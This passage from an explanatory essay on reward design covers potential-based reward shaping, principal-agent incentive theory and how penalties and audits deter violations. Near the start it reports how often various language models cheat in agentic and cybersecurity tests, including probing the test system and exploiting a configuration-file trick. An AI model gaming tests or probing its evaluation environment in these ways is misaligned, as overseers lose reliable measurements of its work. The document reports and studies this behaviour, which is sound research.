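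These are the rates for eight of the 20 models, with the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash taken from InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
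| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Differences this large on the same scenarios show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model, but they don't explain the low rates. A developer might have repaired its training environments, penalised cheating or trained the model on examples of good conduct, or the model might behave better when it recognises a test. Similarly, a high rate doesn't prove that training rewarded cheating. To find out, someone would have to train the same model in two environments that differ only in the loophole.

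How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. A prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

Which of two models cheats more can also depend on the environment. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. When Hu and colleagues showed the same two models ten examples of the configuration-file trick, GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4 percent of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in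 84.9 percent.

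## Which bonuses speed up learning without changing the best behaviour?

Some loopholes come from bonuses that designers add to help an agent learn. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell recounted two such failures in a 1999 paper that also showed how to avoid them. In the first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such failures, it circles the goal instead.) In the second, a soccer robot got a bonus for touching the ball. It learned to stay at the ball and "vibrate" (Parr 2024, *Shaping*), touching the ball continually and never trying to score.

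In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 in total and a step back still gives −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

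The remedy is to subtract as much reward for each step back as the bonus adds for each step forward. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

In general, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

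F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this bonus to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential or transition rule.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

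The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential except the last, so the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect this term because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the whole ranking of policies is unchanged. This meets even Skalse and colleagues' strict standard for unhackable rewards.

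The discount factor in the formula matters, although Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave it out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, then back. With the correct formula, it gets bonuses of 9 and then −10. The second is worth −9 after discounting, so the round trip adds nothing. If the bonus is just the difference in potential, the agent gets 10 and then −10, which is again worth −9 after discounting, so it gains 1 on every loop.

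### What happens when an episode ends

In a task that stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish, and the agent may be able to change it by choosing where to stop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, either of which ends the episode. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

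Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. This rule applies to any state in which an episode stops, including one where the agent runs out of time. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus for the final step, but that only moves the problem back by one step, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials.

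Suppose the parcel robot earns 2 per delivery and nothing for scanning itself, and the scanner can read the same parcel repeatedly. The potential is the number of parcels scanned at least once, reset to zero at the end of the shift, with no discounting. The first scan of each parcel then earns a bonus of 1, and later scans earn nothing. A robot that delivers all four parcels gets 8 from deliveries and 4 in bonuses, then loses 4 when the shift ends, for a total of 8. A robot that scans one parcel for 20 steps gets 1 and loses it when the shift ends, for a total of 0. When every scan earned 1, the totals were 12 and 20.

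Without the reset, the bonus is a one-time reward for reaching a milestone. It is safe in a 20-step shift, but not in a five-step shift. In five steps, the robot could earn 4 by scanning all four parcels or 3 by scanning and delivering one, so it would deliver nothing. With the reset, scanning all four earns 0, and scanning and delivering one earns 2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that milestone bonuses can change which course of action is best. It describes bonuses that an agent collects at every step as more directly harmful, since they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

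### Other forms of bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any bonus without the potential form changes the best policy in some environment. The idea is that with such a bonus, two courses of action from the same state earn different total bonuses. If the agent has to choose between them, and the one with the smaller bonus has a slightly higher base reward, the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

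Jenner and colleagues show that knowing which transitions are impossible, for instance that a robot can't jump diagonally across a grid, usually doesn't give a designer more freedom in choosing bonuses. The converse still holds as long as the agent controls which of the possible next states it reaches in some of the environments that remain possible.

A designer who knows the environment fully can also use some bonuses that lack the potential form. For example, a bonus of 1 for every scan does no harm when the scanner reads each parcel only once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. The potential form is for designers who can't check what their environment allows, which probably includes most people who train agents on complicated tasks.

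### How a bonus speeds up learning

A bonus that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can only help the agent find the good ones sooner. The ideal potential is the value of each state, meaning the most the agent can still expect to earn from there. At the start of a 20-step shift, the parcel robot can earn 8 from deliveries only if it wastes no time. A single useless scan lowers this to 6, so with this potential the robot receives −2 immediately, rather than finding out at the end of the shift that it is one delivery short.

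A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes one that Ng, Harada and Russell used on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and moves succeeded 80 percent of the time. They counted the squares between the agent and the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves, and made the result negative.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state and corrects the table from experience. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent that receives the potential bonus learns and acts just like one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. This holds for nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions from the table. The potential therefore serves as a first guess,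 which experience gradually overrides.

Poor initial estimates can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start too low, the time an agent needs to reach its goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment has no randomness, the growth is only polynomial. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the ordinary rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can make shaping more effective. A poor potential doesn't change the best policy, but training may end before the agent finds it.

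Bonuses for exploring new situations are harder to fit into this form. Researchers have devised ways to convert them. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, however, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these conversions have serious limits and propose an alternative that also depends on the agent's action.

### Mistakes in the base reward

A bonus that preserves the ranking of policies can't fix a base reward that ranks them wrongly. If an agent earns 1 per scan and 2 per delivery, and can scan the same parcel repeatedly, endless scanning remains the best policy whatever potential the bonus uses. The same limit applies to chatbots. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned bonus to a reward model trained on human preferences. If that reward model overrates long answers, a potential-based bonus can't correct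 the error.

Many designers never separate the bonus from the base reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports on a review of 19 papers about self-driving cars, 13 of which shaped their rewards. Knox and his colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely and found that none stated which part of the reward was shaping or used a recognised safe method. They also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher return.

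Knox illustrates this with a car that gets a reward of 1 for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing. It ends with 3, while a parked car gets 0. If the designer had treated progress as a potential and reset it to zero at the end of the drive, the car would have lost the 4 when it crashed and ended with −1. The progress rewards would also cancel on a successful drive, so the designer would have to separately reward arriving, which was her original goal.

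### When a different reward works better

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but a limited agent may never find that policy. Such an agent can sometimes serve the designer better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat choosing the reward as a search problem. They fix an agent, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it.

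In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, with values between −1 and 1, for an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between environments. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04, and when a reward function valued quenched thirst too highly, the agent kept its thirst quenched but gained less fitness.

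The penalty helps because thirst prevents eating in all of these environments. If a thirsty agent could still eat, trips to the water would only waste time. The best reward therefore depends on the environment, even when the designer's goal stays the same.

The answer also depends on the agent. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. They compared a reward for eating worms with one that also favoured actions the bird had not taken recently.

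| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Limited memory, rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 |
| Limited memory, also rewarded for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The designer only wanted the bird to eat worms, but a bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward for the limited bird put nearly seven times as much weight on the recency bonus as on eating. That bonus doesn't have the potential form, because the bird can keep collecting it by moving around.

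In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. A different reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the advantage of a different reward disappears as agents become less limited.

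A reward tuned to one agent may therefore work badly for another. Knox found that 92 percent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. When he and his colleagues returned to the hungry and thirsty agent, they found that the rewards that did best in one learning set-up could do worse than other rewards in a different set-up.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

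A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gets a single score, so developers try to reward good steps along the way. Many cite the 1999 theorem. But in the common version of GRPO, which scores whole answers, a bonus that fully obeys the theorem has no effect. If the potential is zero at the end of every answer, the bonuses for an answer add up to minus the potential of the prompt. This sum is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. To have an effect, the bonus must either count separately for each step or not have the potential form.

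*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score of the reasoning as the potential and adds up the bonuses over the whole answer. The bare question scores zero, so the total bonus equals the finished answer's score. The paper presents this as proof that the best policies don't change, but it leaves in the final potential, which Grześ's rule sets to zero. If two correct answers used to tie, the one with the better reasoning score now earns more. This changes the objective, though developers may well want that.

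*TACO* (2026) rewards a model for useful calls to outside tools. Its potential is the score of a trial answer at a given point in the reasoning, and the bonus is the change in potential across the tool call. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the bonus counted towards the whole attempt, a model that began with a wrong answer and used the tool to correct it would earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a model that was right from the start would earn 1 + 0 = 1. A bonus that also covered the reasoning before the tool call would treat the two alike. *TACO* presents the theorem as an argument that the method is sound rather than as a guarantee, because the trial answers are rough estimates and GRPO rescales the rewards of whole groups.

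*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach, using the potential form only as a guide to what a good step reward looks like. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof. An ideal potential would rise with every valid step and drop sharply at the first error, which would show the model exactly where it went wrong. The paper doesn't compute this potential because that would require the true value of each partial proof, which nobody knows.

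Papers differ on whether developers may improve the potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) builds its potential from a prediction of how much text the model still has to write. It recommends keeping the predictor fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potentials from a model that interprets images, relies on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change. When it does change, the terms of the telescoping sum cancel only if the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent entered, so the program can't recalculate that state's potential in between.

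*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policies stay the same. Ordinary rewards for correct answers don't depend on length, so a model may pad its reasoning to become more confident, and a bonus that preserved the best policies would preserve the padding. *SHAPE* divides the reasoning into segments and discounts the potential more heavily after a long one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a long segment reduces the model's reward by 0.08 when the potential is 0.8, but by only 0.01 when the potential is 0.1. The model can therefore explore with little penalty while it is still unsure, but loses more reward for extra words once it is close to an answer. *SHAPE* replaces the original theorem with a proof that a correct answer of any length still receives more reward than an incorrect one.

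## Can payments, penalties or new surroundings steer an agent with other aims?

A designer who adds a bonus to a training run controls the agent's whole reward, while an employer controls only part of a worker's. A courier, for example, already has preferences about how hard he works and when he gets home. His employer can offer a bonus, threaten a fine or change what the job lets him do, but his own aims stay the same. Economists call the employer the principal and the courier the agent. The same model fits an AI agent that has its own aims, whether from earlier training or because it works for somebody else.

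*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects examples of badly chosen incentives. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their research. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once their side had won, while soldiers in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, regardless of how the war was going. Soldiers in both wars presumably wanted to get home alive. That gave those in the Second World War a reason to fight and those in Vietnam a reason to avoid combat until their tour ended.

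### Paying for what a measure picks up

Suppose the courier can put effort e = (e₁, e₂) into his work, where e₁ goes to delivering parcels and e₂ to handling them carefully. His work is worth f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ to his employer, but she observes only a measure, g·e, and pays him s for each unit of it. The disutility of his effort is ½(e₁² + e₂²), so each extra unit of either kind is more tiring than the last.

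The courier chooses e to maximise s(g·e) − ½|e|², which gives e = sg. His effort always points in the direction of the measure, and the pay rate determines only how much effort he makes. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus its cost to him, is

s(f·g) − ½s²|g|².

It is highest at s = f·g / |g|², where it equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²). If the employer could pay for value directly, the courier would choose e = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal surplus that the measure can achieve:

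(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos² θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this result. (A fixed fee can divide the surplus between the two in any way, so both gain from making it as large as possible.)

In the last two rows of this table, the second kind of effort is faking deliveries instead of taking care.

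| What the employer values | What the measure counts | f | g | Best pay rate | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and care equally | Deliveries only | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| Deliveries and care equally | Both, with double weight on deliveries | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | 90% |
| Deliveries only | Real and faked deliveries alike | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Deliveries only | The same, but faking is three times as productive | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.1 | 10% |

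In the first row, the courier puts one unit of effort into deliveries and none into care. The work is worth 1 and costs him ½, for a surplus of ½. One unit each of deliveries and care would be worth 2 and cost 1, for a surplus of 1. No pay rate can raise the surplus above ½, because care doesn't affect the measure that determines his pay.

In the last row, the employer pays 1 per unit instead of 0.1, and the courier puts one unit of effort into deliveries and three into faking them. The work is worth 1 but costs him 5, so the surplus is −4. In this model, any rate more than twice the best one is worse than no bonus. A low enough rate does some good as long as the angle is below 90 degrees, much as light optimisation pressure can make even a poor proxy useful.

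Luck also affects most measures. If the luck has variance σ² and the courier has risk aversion r, the best rate falls to f·g / (|g|² + rσ²), and the share is multiplied by a further |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²). With rσ² = 1, the first row's rate drops to ½ and its share to 25 percent. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and their risk. An agent that maximises its expected return is indifferent to risk, so only distortion matters for it.

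### When tasks compete for the same effort

So far, paying the courier more for deliveries has not made him less careful, because the two kinds of effort tire him separately. In most jobs, different kinds of effort compete for the same hours and attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) was written during an American debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was even caught giving her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

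Competition between tasks needs one more term in the courier's cost:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + c e₁e₂.

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the courier puts effort into the other. Here e measures his effort relative to what he would do without a bonus, so it can be negative. For the first row of the table, where the measure counts only deliveries, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best rate of 1 − c, and the employer achieves a share (1 − c)/2 of the possible gain. If c is ½, the best rate is ½, and the courier adds two thirds of a unit of delivery effort and cuts his care by a third of a unit. The employer then achieves only 25 percent of the possible gain. As c approaches 1, both the best rate and the gain fall to zero.

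The best rate can be negative. If care were worth three times as much as deliveries, the best rate would be 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so the employer should charge the courier for each delivery. But the courier could avoid the charge by not recording some deliveries. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if an agent can lower the measure without any loss to himself, the best rate is zero whenever the calculation gives a negative one.

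Doing one task well can also make another easier, as when a well-packed van makes deliveries quicker. Budde gives an example with c = −½ in which the share is 75 percent, although the squared cosine is only 50 percent. The cosine rule therefore holds only for tasks that are independent and equally demanding. With other tasks, an employer who chose measures by their angle alone could pick the wrong one.

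In Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing to her. An hour of either takes him the same effort. He enjoys working up to a point, so he will put in some hours for a fixed wage, and because he doesn't mind how he divides them, he can follow the owner's wishes. Even a small bonus for speed makes an hour of rushing worth more to him than an hour of care, so he spends all his time rushing. A fixed wage is therefore best for the owner, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

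The argument relies on a builder who already knows how to build and is willing to do some of the work unpaid. Reinforcement learning often has to instil both the skill and the inclination, and a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies, so the result applies better to behaviour the model already has. A developer who wants to keep a model's careful habits but can't measure them has a reason to keep rewards for speed weak.

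The evidence from firms fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American fast-food chains, which owned about 30 percent of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, strong rewards for sales don't lead a franchisee to neglect the store's long-term value because he owns that too. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force. But Holmstrom and Milgrom derive that pattern from two different mechanisms, so the pattern doesn't show which one is at work.

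### Changing the job instead of the pay

A principal can make a task more attractive by paying for it or by removing the alternatives. Suppose an hour of the courier's work produces 10 for the employer, of which she pays him α. During working hours he can also run private errands, and t hours of these are worth 12t − t² to him. He runs errands until the value of a further hour, 12 − 2t, falls to α.

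If α is 4, he spends four hours on errands. They are worth 32 to him, but four hours of work would have produced 40, so the employer should ban them. If α is 9, he spends only an hour and a half on errands. They are worth 15.75, and working would have produced 15, so she should allow them. She should allow errands whenever α is above 8. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an agent should have more freedom when his pay depends more on his results. Where results are hard to measure, pay has to depend only weakly on them and rules have to be strict, which may be why bureaucracies have so many rules.

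In the parcel depot, the designer can get deliveries with a much smaller payment by removing the robot's alternative than by outbidding it. Suppose the robot's own aim is to scan parcels, and it values each scan at 1. With the scanner that reads parcels repeatedly, delivering all four parcels means giving up 16 of the shift's 20 scans, so the designer has to offer at least 4 per delivery, or 16 per shift, to offset the loss. With the scanner that reads each parcel once, the robot has nothing left to scan after four steps, so any payment for deliveries is enough.

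Researchers call this wider approach environment design. It covers changes to the transition rule as well as to rewards, and it doesn't require a cooperative agent. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* describes a defender who places fake machines on a computer network so that an attacker following his own interests breaks into those.

Another way to change the job is to divide it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two agents share many small tasks and one is to do more work than the other, the one who works more should get all the easily measured tasks and the other all the rest. The principal can then reward the first agent strongly without drawing effort away from the tasks she can't measure. The economist Acemoglu (2026) recommends something similar for AI in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. He suspects that training one large model on a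 succession of narrow metrics distorts its overall behaviour, and would prefer models confined to clearly defined domains, with simpler metrics that are harder to game. This is his opinion, and he offers no test of it. Some tasks also can't be separated. For example, the same lines of code determine whether a coding agent's program passes the tests and whether it does so honestly.

### Buying a whole policy

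A courier makes a series of choices each day, and paying for one of them changes the value of the choices that lead to it. Computer scientists study how to set such payments in Markov decision processes, and call the problem policy teaching. The principal and the agent have different reward functions. The principal can add bonuses to the agent's rewards up to a fixed budget, and the agent then follows the policy with the highest total reward.

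Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, give an example with two choices in a row and a budget of 1. Without a bonus, the agent takes a route worth 8 to it and 2 to the principal. Her favourite route is worth 5 to her but only 6 to the agent, so she would need a bonus of 2. A third route is worth 3.5 to her and 7 to the agent. A bonus of 1 on that route raises the agent's total to 8, and it switches, provided it breaks the tie in her favour. (A potential-based bonus would be no use to her, because it would leave the agent's favourite route unchanged.)

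This plan fails if the agent breaks the tie the other way or values its usual route at 8.1, leaving her with only 2. *Robust Reward Design* shows that she can guard against ties and small errors if she can get the same result without spending her whole budget. With a budget of 1.2, for example, she could offer 1.15 and still succeed if the agent valued its usual route at 8.1.

Finding the best bonuses is hard in general. Suppose an agent is equally likely to arrive at any of three junctions. Getting it to turn left costs 6 at the first junction and 5 at each of the others, and is worth 8 to the principal at the first and 5 at each of the others. The first junction offers the most value for its cost, but with a budget of 10, paying for it leaves only 4, which is too little for either of the others. Paying for the other two instead costs 10 and is worth 10. This is the knapsack problem, which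 is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. It is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Since bonus problems include knapsack problems, they are NP-hard too.

The problem is easy if the principal already knows which policy she wants the agent to follow. The bonuses must then make that policy earn at least as much as any other, a condition that can be written as linear inequalities in the bonuses. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, solve this problem with a linear program, a standard method that handles very large cases. The hard part is choosing which of many affordable policies to aim for.

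Ben-Porat and colleagues also identify two kinds of environment where an algorithm can get close to the best answer in reasonable time:

- In a tree, each state has only one state leading to it, though chance may decide which branch the agent takes. An efficient bonus only just compensates the agent, so it ends up with the same total as without a bonus (8, in the example). The algorithm can therefore work backwards from the ends of the branches. It matches the best result possible with budget B while overspending by at most a chosen fraction, and halving that fraction makes the guaranteed running time eight times longer.
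- In an environment without chance and with a fixed number of steps H, the algorithm keeps track of which combinations of returns for the two parties are attainable. For a chosen precision ε, it overspends by at most Hε and comes within Hε of the best result. With 20 steps and ε = 0.01, both margins are 0.2.

All this assumes the principal knows what the agent wants. If she doesn't, she can learn it from how the agent behaves. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, offer incentives and use the agent's responses to narrow down its reward function. If a courier refuses a detour for 5 but accepts it for 8, his minimum price is between 5 and 8. In their experiments, the method generally found the best incentives within a few rounds. A courier who understood the method would have a reason to refuse 8 as well and wait for a better offer.

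The principal may also be unable to see the agent's actions. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study contracts that pay for outcomes instead. In one state of their example, the agent can make an effort, which lowers its reward by 0.8, and succeed 90 percent of the time, or make no effort and succeed 10 percent of the time. A success is worth about 1.56 to the principal, and she can't charge the agent for a failure.

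If she pays b per success, effort is worthwhile for the agent when 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. If she pays 1, she expects 0.9 × (1.56 − 1), or about 0.5, from that decision alone, compared with 0.16 if she pays nothing. If she could see the effort, she could pay exactly 0.8 for it and expect 0.6. The difference of 0.1 goes to the agent, which earns more than its effort costs because she has to pay for success, which the agent only partly controls.

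When a task has many steps, each contract must also account for what the agent expects from later ones. Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best policy given the contracts and finding the best contracts given that policy. If the task is fully known and has T steps, this process converges within T + 1 rounds. They also trained contracts for a game in which two agents collect coins, and each gains five times as much from a coin of its own colour. With the same total subsidy, the learned contracts led to much higher total welfare than a simple hand-written payment rule, so how the subsidy is distributed matters a good deal, as it did with the knapsack.

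### Gaps in the contract

No contract covers every situation, because the people who write it can't foresee them all and some things that matter, such as courtesy, are too vague for a court to verify. Economists call such contracts incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that a proxy reward is incomplete for much the same reasons.

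"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human employee's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but he would walk around it because he knows what his employer would say, what his colleagues would think and perhaps what a court would decide. Laws and customs supply terms that his contract leaves out.

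Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should not hope to write a complete reward function, and that AI systems need a way to learn and apply the terms left unwritten. This explains why a fixed wage can work for a builder. The owner doesn't have to specify good workmanship, because the builder already has a fair idea of what it is. Today's language models have also learned that people don't want broken vases. But a contract works partly because breaking its unwritten terms has bad consequences for the employee. If an agent's own aims conflict with those terms, knowing them is no substitute for such consequences.

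### When a violation doesn't pay

Suppose a violation gains the agent G if nobody notices, and costs it L if somebody does, in which case it also loses the gain. Compliance earns zero. If p is the probability of detection, the violation doesn't pay when

(1 − p)G < pL, or equivalently p > G / (G + L).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the agent breaks even when its chance of being caught is 10/50, or 20 percent. It then expects to gain 0.8 × 10 = 8 and to lose 0.2 × 40 = 8. If it could keep the gain after being caught, the break-even chance would rise to 25 percent. If instead honest work earned it 3, the break-even chance would fall to 14 percent, so paying for compliance makes up for some missing detection.

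Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use this condition for a trading program that reports to a risk manager program. They also count the cost of writing reports. If a false report costs 2 more to produce than a true one, the break-even point falls to 8/50, or 16 percent. (Their printed formula has the two costs the wrong way round.)

The detection rate depends on how often the manager audits and how likely each audit is to find a false claim. In this set-up, a report makes four kinds of claim, and an audit may check only some of them. If one claim is false and each audit checks one claim at random, auditing every report gives a detection rate of 25 percent. With a penalty of 40, that is enough to deter a false claim that would gain the agent 10. Auditing every second report lowers the rate to 12.5 percent, which is too low to deter it.

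Their experiment, in which GPT-4.1 played both the trader and the manager, provides less evidence about the penalty. When the trader had to make checkable claims, few bad proposals got through, however often the manager audited. The manager also rejected ambiguous proposals that came without such claims, and that rule may explain most of the result. The condition assumes that an agent weighs expected gains and losses, but language models told about a penalty for wrong answers have often ignored it. During training the agent doesn't need to do this, because a policy that commits the violation receives (1 − p)G − pL on average whether or not the model calculates that amount.

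A larger penalty can make up for rare detection. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 lowers the break-even detection rate to 10 percent, and one of 990 lowers it to 1 percent. But if the chance of detection is zero, the violation earns 10 whatever the penalty. This can be true of some violations even when the average detection rate is well above zero. If an agent has two ways to break a rule, and the principal detects one of them 40 percent of the time and the other never, the average is 20 percent, but an agent that knows the difference will always choose the second, and a larger penalty gives it a stronger reason to do so.

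Large penalties also fall on the innocent. Suppose the principal wrongly punishes compliant agents with probability q. Compliance then earns −qL instead of zero, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)G < (p − q)L.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, but loses that gain and receives a penalty of 40 if detected. The detection rate needed to deter it is 20 percent if compliant agents are never punished, and 24 percent if they are wrongly punished 5 percent of the time. The penalty deters the agent only if violating makes punishment more likely, so no penalty works, however large, when the principal punishes compliant agents as often as violators.

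Patty and Penn (2025) prove in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* that a principal who judges agents as accurately as possible almost never gets the most compliance. In their model, each agent decides whether to comply, at a cost that varies from agent to agent. The principal sees a noisy score for each agent and rewards everyone above a cut-off announced in advance. Compliance is highest at the cut-off where complying most increases an agent's chance of reward. This is the score that compliers and violators are equally likely to get, and it doesn't depend on how many agents comply. The most accurate cut-off does depend on that number, so the two coincide only if exactly half the agents would comply at the first one, which is true for almost no distribution of costs.

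For example, suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for compliers and −1 for violators. With a cut-off of 0, compliers get the reward 84 percent of the time and violators 16 percent, so complying raises an agent's chance of reward by 68 percentage points. Now suppose 90 percent of agents comply. Most scores below 0 then come from unlucky compliers, and if nobody changed their behaviour, the principal would make the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of about −1.1. Compliers would get the reward 98 percent of the time and violators 54 percent. Her judgements would be right 93 percent of the time instead of 84, but the advantage of complying would shrink to 44 points, and some agents would stop complying. In Patty and Penn's model, the principal anticipates this reaction, and her most accurate cut-off still differs from the one that produces the most compliance.

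The result depends on the principal keeping to the rule she announced. Once the agents have acted, a principal who cares about accuracy will want to be more lenient if most of them complied. A developer who tunes a cheating detector for accuracy on mostly honest runs also chooses leniency. If 99 percent of runs are honest, the most accurate cut-off in this example catches only about one violation in ten, while a cut-off of 0 would catch 84 percent.

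## Does rewarding a behaviour change what an agent wants?

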